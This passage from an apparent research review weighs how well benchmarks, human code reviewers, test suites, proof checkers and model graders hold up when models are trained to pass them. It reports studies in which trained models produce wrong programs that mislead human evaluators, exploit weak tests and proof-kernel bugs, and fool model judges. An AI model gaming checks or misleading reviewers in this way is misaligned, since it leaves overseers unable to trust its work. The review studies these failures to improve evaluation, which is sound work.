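Benchmark operators can prevent the simplest forms of copying without changing the tests. Epoch AI removes all later project history and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar precautions but warns that more powerful models may find other ways to game the evaluation.

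### Are people harder to fool?

The best direct evidence about people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce output that people are likely to approve. The researchers asked people to judge a model's work from before and after this training, without telling them which version had produced it. The table shows how often people accepted wrong work, counting only problems that both versions got wrong.

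| Work | What training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Answers about a long text | Predicted approval by careful evaluators | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers about a long text | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Training raised evaluators' approval of the model's programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved the programs' correctness. The evaluators were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

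The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer small functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators therefore relied more on running tests, usually a few simple ones. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test, but some from the trained model passed them all.

In this experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train the coding model on them, so they rewarded it for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs that way. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The coding result is therefore also evidence about weak tests, and it shows that a person who checks code with similar tests may miss the same faults. When the researchers trained the model on the full test suites instead,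 its wrong programs misled people far less often and it solved more problems.

The question-answering results are closer to training on human approval, but they don't involve code or mathematics, and people had only three minutes per answer. The models were also small and are now old. A maintainer with a day to examine a patch might be much harder to mislead than a student with ten minutes, but a current model might be more persuasive. None of the later studies described here repeats the experiment with human judges.

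Gupta and Joshi describe a related result in which training against a model judge that reasoned before giving its verdict produced writing that also fooled a separate model judge. The researchers had meant to use that second judge as the reference. Persuasive tricks can therefore carry over from one model judge to another, and they may also fool a human reviewer who took no part in training.

### Which checks hold up best?

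A proof assistant should lose the least reliability when a system is trained or selected to pass its checks, if someone sets the formal statement in advance. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their limit on repeated sampling because they assume that such checkers never accept a wrong proof. The recent kernel bugs show that this assumption is not quite true, and a model could learn in training to reuse such a bug until developers fixed it.

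The protection is weaker when a model also writes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. Even so, training a model with these proofs as a check on the answer that most of its attempts agreed on gave almost the same results as training with known correct answers. In one comparison, the average scores were 35.40 with the proofs and 35.56 with the known answers.

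Rule-based answer matching also remains fairly reliable when models are trained against it, because it rarely accepts a wrong final answer. Most of its errors are rejections of right answers. These can still have odd effects on training. In one experiment, a model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

How well a test suite resists exploitation depends heavily on what the model can access. In an experiment with agents that use software tools, better protection of the tests cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved. Model graders are harder to repair. After researchers retrained two graders to resist known tricks, a new search found other tricks that made them accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers.

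The available evidence does not show whether human review loses more or less reliability than a good test suite when a system is trained to pass it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the false acceptance rate of students reviewing programs rose by 18.3 percentage points, much less than the near-total collapses of some model graders. But those graders supplied the reward throughout training, while the students saw only the finished programs. A fair comparison would require training one model on human reviewers' verdicts and another on a test suite's results, then measuring how often each check accepted wrong programs from the model trained against it.
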